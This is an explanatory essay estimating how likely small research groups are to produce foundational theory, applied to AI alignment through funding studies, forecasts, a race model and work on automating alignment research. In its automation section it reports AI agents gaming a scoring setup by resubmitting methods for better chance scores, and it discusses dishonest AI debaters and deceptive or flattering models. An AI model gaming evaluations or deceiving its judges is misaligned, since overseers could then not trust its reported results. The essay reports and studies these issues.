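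Azoulay and colleagues took 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. They compared changes in the HHMI scientists' output with changes in the output of two other groups, 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a special NIH award for highly promising projects. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before 1993.

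HHMI support raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39 percent relative to the prizewinners, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also published about 35 percent more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect both results from people who were taking bigger risks.

This is much better evidence than Braben's count, because citations come from other people and the comparison scientists were also very able. But HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. The institute's prestige may also attract good students and extra citations. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true", and says Azoulay is unsure how well the model would scale beyond a narrow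 elite.

The study measures an improvement, so it doesn't show how often groups succeed. If freedom and time also doubled a group's chance of finding a foundational theory, a 1 percent chance would become 2 percent. The effect is far from certain to carry over to foundational theory, since a laboratory can write several highly cited papers without changing the basis of its subject.

### Groups that people study because they succeeded

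Sociologists have mostly studied groups after they succeeded. In 1972 Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins published a comparison in *Science* of several tightly knit groups. *Mapping the Structure of Science* summarises their result as showing that small, socially coherent groups "are capable of producing major changes within disciplines". The groups typically had an acknowledged leader, a home base and a fairly short period of intense work. Mullins had developed his ideas by studying the phage group, whose success was by then undisputed.

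Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes the theory Mullins built from this work. At first a few scientists share a new way of seeing a problem, perhaps without knowing one another. Pairs and trios then begin to talk regularly and write together. If things go well, a cluster forms at one or a few institutions, usually with three or more established researchers and their students. The cluster finally becomes a specialty, with its own training and jobs, and its members lose some of their sense of community. To get that far, a group needs a research programme, someone to organise it, a place to train students, and money.

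Groups that failed often had these traits too. Hilbert's group had a famous leader, a home in Göttingen, a written programme and about a decade of intense work. Lenat's had a leader, a programme and more money than Hilbert's. Griffith and Mullins chose groups that had already changed their fields, so their study, like the lists of famous groups, can't show how often groups with these traits succeed. Mullins thought, probably rightly, that most groups have no effect on the course of science, but he did not count them.

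Murray (1994), in *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, tested the theory more fairly by including some leading theorists of language around whom no group ever formed. He compared cases ranging from isolated scholars to groups that dominated whole disciplines, and then simplified the theory. However, he studied only theorists prominent enough for a historian to find.

Later case studies have the same limitation. Popular choices include the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy; Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which developed much of modern personal computing; and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Such groups tended to have very able people, a clear purpose, a lot of freedom, and few enough members that everyone knew one another. MIRI had most of these traits too. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gathered brilliant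 people without giving them a common purpose, and it still produced a good deal of important work.

Some broader evidence on shared purpose comes from a 2009 meta-analysis of workplace teams. Ute Hülseger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between having a clear vision and being innovative, the strongest of any factor they examined. Differences in vision would account for about a quarter of the variation in innovation. But most of those teams were doing ordinary work, and doing well may make it easier for a team to agree on a vision.

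Following a group from early on avoids some of these problems. Parker (2025) spent fifteen years observing the Resilience Alliance, a small group that developed a new theory of how societies and ecosystems affect each other. He emphasises the members' faith, solidarity and fun, and the remote islands where they met. His study gives unusually close evidence of how a theory group works, but it covers only one group that lasted.

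### What grant reviewers can predict

Funders ask experts to judge which proposals will succeed. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested these judgements on more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared the scores that panels of scientists had given each proposal with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

Grants with better review scores tended to produce better results, even among scientists with similar records, institutions and career stages. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (a typical difference between two funded proposals) produced 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. If a hundred average grants produced ten high-impact papers, a hundred with that worse score would produce about eight. So reviewers can predict results to some extent, but not nearly well enough to identify the few grants that will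 matter most.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20 percent, because panels now have to choose mostly among proposals of that quality. Within this range, the scores predicted poorly which grants would be productive. The two findings are compatible, since reviewers can often tell a good proposal from a mediocre one without being able to rank the good ones. Both analyses leave out proposals that NIH rejected, so neither measures how many successes the panels missed.

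Radical proposals may be harder still to judge. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to expert evaluators at a medical school, who gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This partly supports Braben's complaint about peer review, but many novel ideas are wrong, and the experiment did not show which proposals would have worked.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

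Experts do better when the question is narrow and the answer comes soon. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how much effort online workers would put into a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the academics. More senior or specialised academics did no better than the rest.

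Researchers can also often predict whether someone else's finding will hold up when the experiment is repeated. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined data from four projects that repeated published psychology and economics experiments. Before the results were in, other researchers had bet on them in prediction markets. The markets were right in 73 percent of 103 cases, where random guessing would have been right about half the time.

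Language models now have some ability to predict experimental results. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2025) took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a plausible but different result. Models picked the real abstract 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for 171 human experts. The models had presumably learned patterns from thousands of earlier papers, which helps when a new experiment resembles old ones but much less when the idea has no precedent.

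Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to picking research programmes. Given two ideas for improving an AI system, a model had to predict which would score higher on standard tests. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search the literature. On ideas about language processing, it was 64 percent accurate and human experts were 49 percent accurate, about chance. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, its accuracy was 77 percent, while the best general models then available, without the extra training, did no better than chance.

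Most of those ideas came from conference papers, and researchers rarely publish an idea that failed completely. The trained model was right about 64 percent of the time on new, unpublished ideas. Today's models are much stronger and may well do better. But Wen and colleagues could train and test their model because they had thousands of comparisons, each with an answer within months. Attempts to found a science have been few and take decades, so people and models have had little chance to learn from them.

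A modest ability to choose between two ideas also does little to help predict a rare event. Suppose 1 in 100 groups will succeed, and a forecaster correctly labels 77 percent of the successes and 77 percent of the failures. Out of 10,000 groups, the forecaster picks 77 of the 100 that will succeed but also 2,277 of the 9,900 that will fail. A group the forecaster picks has about a 3 percent chance of success, up from 1 percent but still very low.

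### Forecasts about AI and alignment

Public forecasts about AI mostly concern harm and rarely address whether anyone will find a theory that prevents it. In late 2023 AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 percent. They asked others about the same outcome from future AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5 percent.

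Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the answer to the broader question should have been at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the lower answer to the broader one suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate and reacted to the wording.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 found even larger disagreements. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates stayed far apart. Good forecasting records come from questions that resolve within a few years, so they may not show who is right about 2100.

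Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance may still doubt that alignment theory will succeed. They may think that dangerous AI is far off, that practical methods will be enough without a theory, or that governments will stop the work in time. Someone else may expect researchers to find a good theory and AI builders to ignore it. The surveys did not include questions about how likely each of these outcomes is, so their results are not enough to estimate a small group's chances. The published forecasts about MIRI are more relevant, but Dewey's figures were conditional on the theory being finished.

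### A rate for one group with one goal

Venture Research provides the only success rate here for small groups attempting radical work, and that rate is almost certainly too high to apply to a group that needs one particular theory. Its researchers could change direction whenever they liked, and Braben counted any discovery that he himself judged to be major as a success.

If outside judges accepted only 4 of his 16 successes as foundational, and in two of those four the group had found what it originally set out to find, the adjusted rate would be 2 of 37, or about 5 percent. Stricter judges might accept only one case, or about 3 percent, or none. These fractions are guesses, and nobody has carried out such a review.

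Braben had also chosen the 37 groups from 10,000 applicants. A group with no outside evidence of its talent is more like the applicants as a whole. If two of the 10,000 reached a foundational goal they had set in advance, the rate was 0.02 percent. That is probably too low, because some of the people Braben did not fund may have succeeded elsewhere, and many of the proposals were presumably not serious.

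These sources therefore allow estimates from a small fraction of 1 percent to about 40 percent. The top figure requires accepting Braben's count and ignoring the difference between making any discovery and making one chosen in advance. For a group with high ratings from independent judges and about a decade of secure funding, 1 to 10 percent seems a reasonable starting estimate. The rate of 7 percent per decade for famous conjectures falls within this range, although it counts proofs by anyone.

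None of the funded groups had to finish before a rival built something, so a deadline should lower the estimate. Longer and freer grants might raise it, perhaps up to double if the HHMI result applies here. A good reviewer score should raise it only slightly.

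## What the record implies for planning alignment research

The starting estimate of 1 to 10 percent per decade does not yet account for the need to reach the theory before dangerous AI arrives. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this deadline matters.

### The race model

Suppose the theory has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives, and so does dangerous capability. Call the yearly rates a and c. In any given week, the chances of the two arrivals are in the ratio a to c, so

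P(theory first) = a / (a + c)

A group with a 10 percent chance of finding the theory within 20 years, which is near the middle of the range, has a rate of a = −ln(0.9)/20, or about 0.005 per year. If dangerous capability has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 5 years, its rate is c = ln(2)/5, or about 0.139 per year. The group then finishes first about 4 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, so this example only shows how the answer depends on them.

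| Chance of theory | Median time to dangerous capability | Theory comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 20 years | 5 years | 4% |
| 10% in 20 years | 20 years | 13% |
| Ten times that rate | 5 years | 28% |
| Ten times that rate | 20 years | 60% |
| Ten times that rate | 6 months | 4% |

Slowing capabilities while speeding up theory works far better than doing either alone. In the last row, capabilities and theory both advance ten times faster, so the two effects cancel out. The speedup still does some harm, because governments and everyone else have less time to prepare.

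A median of five years may be too long. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the June 2026 announcement by the founders of a new alignment organisation, says that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. With a median of two and a half years, the figure in the first row falls to 2 percent. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. A theory probably becomes more likely as partial results accumulate, but capabilities researchers are also getting more money and better tools.

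The model so far treats the theory as one discovery that could come at any time. The odds are worse if the work consists of steps that researchers must take in order. If the theory takes 15 years on average and the median time to capability is 5 years, a single-step theory comes first 32 percent of the time. With three successive steps averaging 5 years each, the theory comes first only 21 percent of the time, because an early finish requires luck at every step. If the work always takes exactly 15 years, the theory comes first 12.5 percent of the time.

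With a 20-year median for capability, the single step is finished before capability arrives 66 percent of the time, and the three serial steps 62 percent of the time. The extra time doubles the chance for the single step and triples it for the three steps. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is highly serial therefore has an especially strong reason to want capabilities research to slow down.

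### Recognising a solution and using it

Even when a theory arrives first, people still have to accept it, and then someone has to build it into a real system. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the 4 percent becomes 1 percent and the 28 percent becomes 7 percent.

Wei Dai's outside view is that philosophers have fully settled almost no questions, which is a reason to doubt that people would recognise a correct theory. One commenter on *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* objected that this record reflects a selection effect, since people stop calling a problem philosophical once someone solves it. Wei Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones where people could check a proposed answer by proof or experiment, and he did not think the problems in designing a Friendly AI were like that. Another commenter answered that nobody can reliably tell in advance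 which problems will be checkable.

Wei Dai saw Solomonoff induction, one of MIRI's own precedents, as a warning. Like Bayesian decision theory, it looked very good at first and later turned out to be incomplete. He did not see how MIRI, if it had produced ideas of that quality, could have become confident enough to build them permanently into an AI.

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubted that anyone had to settle such questions first. He thought people might build an AI that pursues what they would want if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves them in control while they go on thinking. He argued that there are usually many ways to achieve a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same hard problem. Wei Dai said that "remain in control" is hard to define when an AI influences the options people see. Christiano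 replied that people often achieve things they can't define formally. That seems right, but it gives them no way to check that they have succeeded.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai compares aligning an AI with cryptography. Some systems with published security proofs turned out years later to be insecure because the proofs made false assumptions about what an attacker could do, even though other people had every incentive to find the flaws. Securing a message is much simpler than aligning an AI. Wei Dai would be more comfortable with a design that thousands of first-rate researchers had examined for years, which a small team working fast and in secret cannot arrange. A respondent pointed out that experts can still know a system is secure in certain senses, under stated assumptions.

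A planner should allow time for checking a theory after it is developed. Mathematicians needed about three years to write out the details of Perelman's proof. If checking an alignment theory took three years on average, and the median time until the relevant AI capability arrived was five years, the theory's chance of being ready in time would fall by about 30 percent. Computers can now check a formal proof in a day, but they can't tell whether its assumptions fit a real AI.

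Whether an alignment theory gets used depends on whoever is building the most capable systems. Wei Dai expected safety methods to depend on how a given AI works, so careful developers would have to stop and devise new methods after every advance while others went ahead. On that view, even a published and accepted theory could go unused because a company in a race doesn't want to take the time to apply it.

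He also worried that theory would speed up capabilities. MIRI's work on reflection and decision theory might help anyone building an AI, in which case its main effect could be to shorten the time available. Someone replied that the work on reflection had more to do with keeping an AI's goals stable than with making it intelligent. AI developers have hardly used logical induction, for example, so MIRI's mathematics probably did little harm. A theory that explains why neural networks learn could do much more, because engineers would want it too.

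Christiano would tentatively favour something that brings serious safety work forward twice as much as it brings AI forward, and he would call it a clear win at ten times as much. In the race model, any project that multiplies a by more than it multiplies c improves the odds. Christiano's stricter threshold makes sense because if AI arrives earlier, there is also less time for every other precaution.

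### How many people work on alignment theory

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. These rough estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 counted in the analysis.

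Very few of the 600 worked on theory. The table in the analysis lists four people at ARC and a total of eight at three agent foundations groups, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal. It lists another ten at Timaeus and Simplex, which it classes as interpretability groups but which also do theory. These 22 people are about 4 percent of technical staff, though the count leaves out academics, independent researchers and theorists inside AI companies.

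Estimates of the number of capabilities researchers are even rougher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a widely read post from 2023, put it at about 100,000, against 300 in alignment. Most of the 100,000 were not building frontier systems, so the ratio overstates how far frontier developers outnumber alignment researchers. The gap may be widening. Technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year, while a commenter on the 2025 analysis estimated growth in capabilities research at 30 to 40 percent.

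People disagree about which safety researchers to count. In *PSA*, a post from June 2026, two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align a superintelligence. The exceptions they named were ARC, Resolution (a new organisation), parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. They wrote that most other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how to contain them, or work on policy. A respondent estimated that "a few hundred" people work directly on alignment, counting those who try to make current models more honest or to understand how their training generalises.

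The choice between these counts depends on whether methods for current models will carry over to much more capable ones. The respondent expects that many will, and thinks it would be a huge mistake to dismiss gradual progress. Another commenter said that five years earlier, many people had assumed that building a general AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which would also show how to steer it. Companies then made great progress without that understanding, according to the commenter, and this left theorists with no obvious place to contribute.

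### What the theory groups have produced

ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to estimate how often it will do something so rare that testing might never reveal it. In 2025 it published a conjecture about when such explanations exist. Roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit, there should be a short piece of advice that lets a fast program recognise this. The conjecture is precise enough for outside mathematicians to work on, although proving it would not by itself make any AI safer.

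Another line of theory concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. But a dishonest debater may be able to make an argument too long and complicated for its opponent to find the flaw. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a form of debate in which the honest side can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in how probable each step is. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would lead neural networks to play the strategies in the proof.

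Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the shape of its error function around the weights it settles on. The group has used its methods on models with billions of weights. But Resolution's founders, who include Timaeus's head of research, acknowledged that no theoretical alignment group had yet affected how companies train their largest models.

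Resolution is trying to change this by building a bigger organisation. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, combining researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Research directors under him choose their own topics and staff, and the founders hope that one group's partial result will fill a gap in another's. For example, researchers might use learning theory to work out when to intervene during training, and debate to work out what to teach the model at that point.

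*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder took six weeks to go from the first conversation to a confirmed grant. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant is about eight times what MIRI spent from 2017 to 2020. Alignment theory therefore had much more money by late 2026 than the 2025 counts suggest, although finding experienced theorists takes longer than awarding a grant. Resolution has not yet had time to produce much work to judge.

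### Independent groups and a wider field

If groups succeed or fail independently, their rates add up. Ten groups that each have a 10 percent chance of success in 20 years give the 28 percent in the table. The funder doesn't have to guess which one will succeed, which matters because reviewers can rarely identify the best groups in advance.

Soares, then running MIRI, doubted that extra researchers would bring a solution much sooner. He observed that alignment researchers do not "stack", because each new person with a strong vision starts in a new direction and does little to speed up the others. He had tried several ways to get such people to lead work in the same direction, without success. In his toy model, every promising path takes 30 years, so ten people on ten paths still need 30 years. If the median estimate for when AI reaches the relevant capabilities is 5 years away, their chance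 of finishing in time is less than 2 percent, however many paths there are.

Soares also thought that good support might double one such researcher's speed. That would cut 30 years to 15 and raise the chance to 12.5 percent. In this extreme version of the problem, a funder should help existing researchers work faster before looking for new ones. But real paths must differ in length, and a funder who backs several is more likely to include a short one. The case for diversity is strong unless theorists have good reason to think every path is long.

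Groups that share an assumption can also all fail for the same reason. Ten independent groups would have a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 15 percent chance of being right, that chance can't be higher than 15 percent. Groups that recruit from the same small community and seek money from the same funder are likely to share assumptions. Resolution gives its directors a lot of freedom, but it started with a single funder and brought together people from two previously separate groups. The benefit of bringing them together is that they can exchange ideas daily, which may matter more if only a few years remain.

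The usual alternative is to add more researchers. More people can test more ideas, find more errors and train newcomers, and 22 theorists is a tiny number for any subject. But if progress grows with the square root of headcount, making progress ten times faster takes a hundred times as many people, or about 2,200. Resolution's founders say there are already too few experienced researchers to start new teams, and that their own hiring may make this worse. They also don't plan to train people who still need a lot of guidance.

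The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a different objection, that growth can lower a field's standards. Ideas spread through a large field if they appeal to its typical member, so a few excellent researchers can't keep weak ideas from becoming popular. A small community of unusually able people might therefore do better than a whole field. The rejection of Merkle's first paper supports this.

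A critic replied that a small community also has a typical member, so it does better only if its members are better, and that a large field could choose people more carefully too. But a few leaders can decide whom to admit to one laboratory, while nobody controls admission to a whole field. Those leaders may also choose people who agree with them, however, and even Hilbert's group believed a faulty proof. A field large enough to contain several separate, selective groups would keep much of the benefit Wentworth describes, and each group would have outsiders to check its work.

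### Slowing capabilities

A slowdown gives every approach more time, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't require choosing the right researchers. MIRI had reached this view by 2023, and Wei Dai's 2025 post ends with the same view. *Announcing* (Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger, 2026) quotes a June statement from Anthropic that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic endorsed only having the option, whereas MIRI wants a halt.

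Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as counterexamples to the common objection that nobody can stop a profitable technology. These measures effectively stopped both industries, but only regionally, and farmers and engineers elsewhere carried on. A regional limit on AI might mostly change who builds the dangerous system.

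AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses this objection and a related one, that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies and leaves the reckless ones in front. In the race model, if the most careful of five equally capable companies stops, the capability rate falls by a fifth and the chance that theory comes first rises from 3.7 to 4.5 percent. But the company most likely to have used the theory is no longer in the race, and that loss could easily outweigh the benefit of the slowdown. This argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds all five.

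A slowdown also doesn't produce a theory by itself. By assumption, the group in the first row would have only a 10 percent chance of success even if capabilities research stopped completely for 20 years. People would have to use the time to expand and improve alignment research, or to find some other way to make AI safe.

Astral Codex Ten points out that people worried about safety started the leading AI companies, partly for safety reasons. Those founders hoped to be more careful than whoever would otherwise have come first, but they also sped capabilities up, which added to c. Planners should allow for the possibility that a well-meant new project will do the same.

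### Having AI do the theory

In 2013 Carl Shulman argued in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that MIRI's optimism about small groups implied another plan. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems, not much more intelligent than people but running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. At that speed 50 years of work takes 15 days, even if the extra workers contribute nothing. The argument also holds for work that has to be done in sequence, because each AI would think faster.

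Wei Dai answered that an AI might be powerful at technical work and still be unable to solve philosophical problems, in which case it would probably help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers. He added that a project that does 50 years of work in a month leaves people hardly any time to check it.

Shulman suggested dividing the work into small tasks that people or other AIs could check, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. He thought AIs with unbalanced abilities could still help build better-balanced ones, or software to detect bad behaviour. He also noted that the leader in past arms races had usually been more than a month ahead. Thirteen years later, AI systems routinely find machine-checkable proofs, but the leading AI companies have sometimes reached the same result on the same day. If a leader's nearest rival is two months behind on average and alignment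 takes one month, the leader has about a 60 percent chance of finishing before the rival catches up. If alignment takes six months, the chance is about 5 percent.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best recent evidence for Shulman's side. The researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each problem at once. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and shared their results. The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect one a method closed. This was averaged over several tests in a way that made the score zero if the method failed any of them.

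The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one behaviour from a subset of seven. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. By then, a team of five agents at $4 an hour each would have spent about $130 on model use, while Chen and colleagues paid each researcher $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

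Chen and colleagues say the comparison favours the agents, because people had one attempt and the agents' figure is the best of about 150. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4 percent of the runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. More importantly for theory, somebody had already decided what counted as deception and how to measure it. When the agents worked from only one test, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

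Open-ended research seems to be harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies from July and finds preliminary evidence that agents could not yet do such research by themselves. This limit applies to capabilities research too, though the paper's authors caution that AI might speed up the field without this ability. Two cases is a very small sample, and AI improved a good deal over the following months.

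The race between alignment and capabilities research depends largely on which one AI helps more. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from AISI, argues that alignment has few tasks where researchers can safely use trial and error. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous superintelligence to find out whether their theory was right. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, but have only human judgement to assess whether an AI is aligned.

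*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit that description, but theory about systems that don't exist yet fits it much less well.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how AIs doing alignment research could make a disastrous mistake even without hidden motives. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, which matters when people combine many results to judge whether a system is safe. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has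 a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least 5 percent, and adding more studies that depend on the same assumption won't bring it below that.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, helped found Resolution a month later, which is relying heavily on automation. They expect theory to help because researchers can test ideas with both proofs and experiments, and so reject more false progress. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that current models are worse at it than the best people, and that automation may not work in time.

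Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up theory or capabilities research, partly because companies keep their data private. The effect on which comes first could be large in either direction. With the inputs from the first row, the chance that theory comes first rises from 4 to 11 percent if AI makes theory ten times faster and capabilities three times faster, and falls to 1 percent if those factors are swapped.
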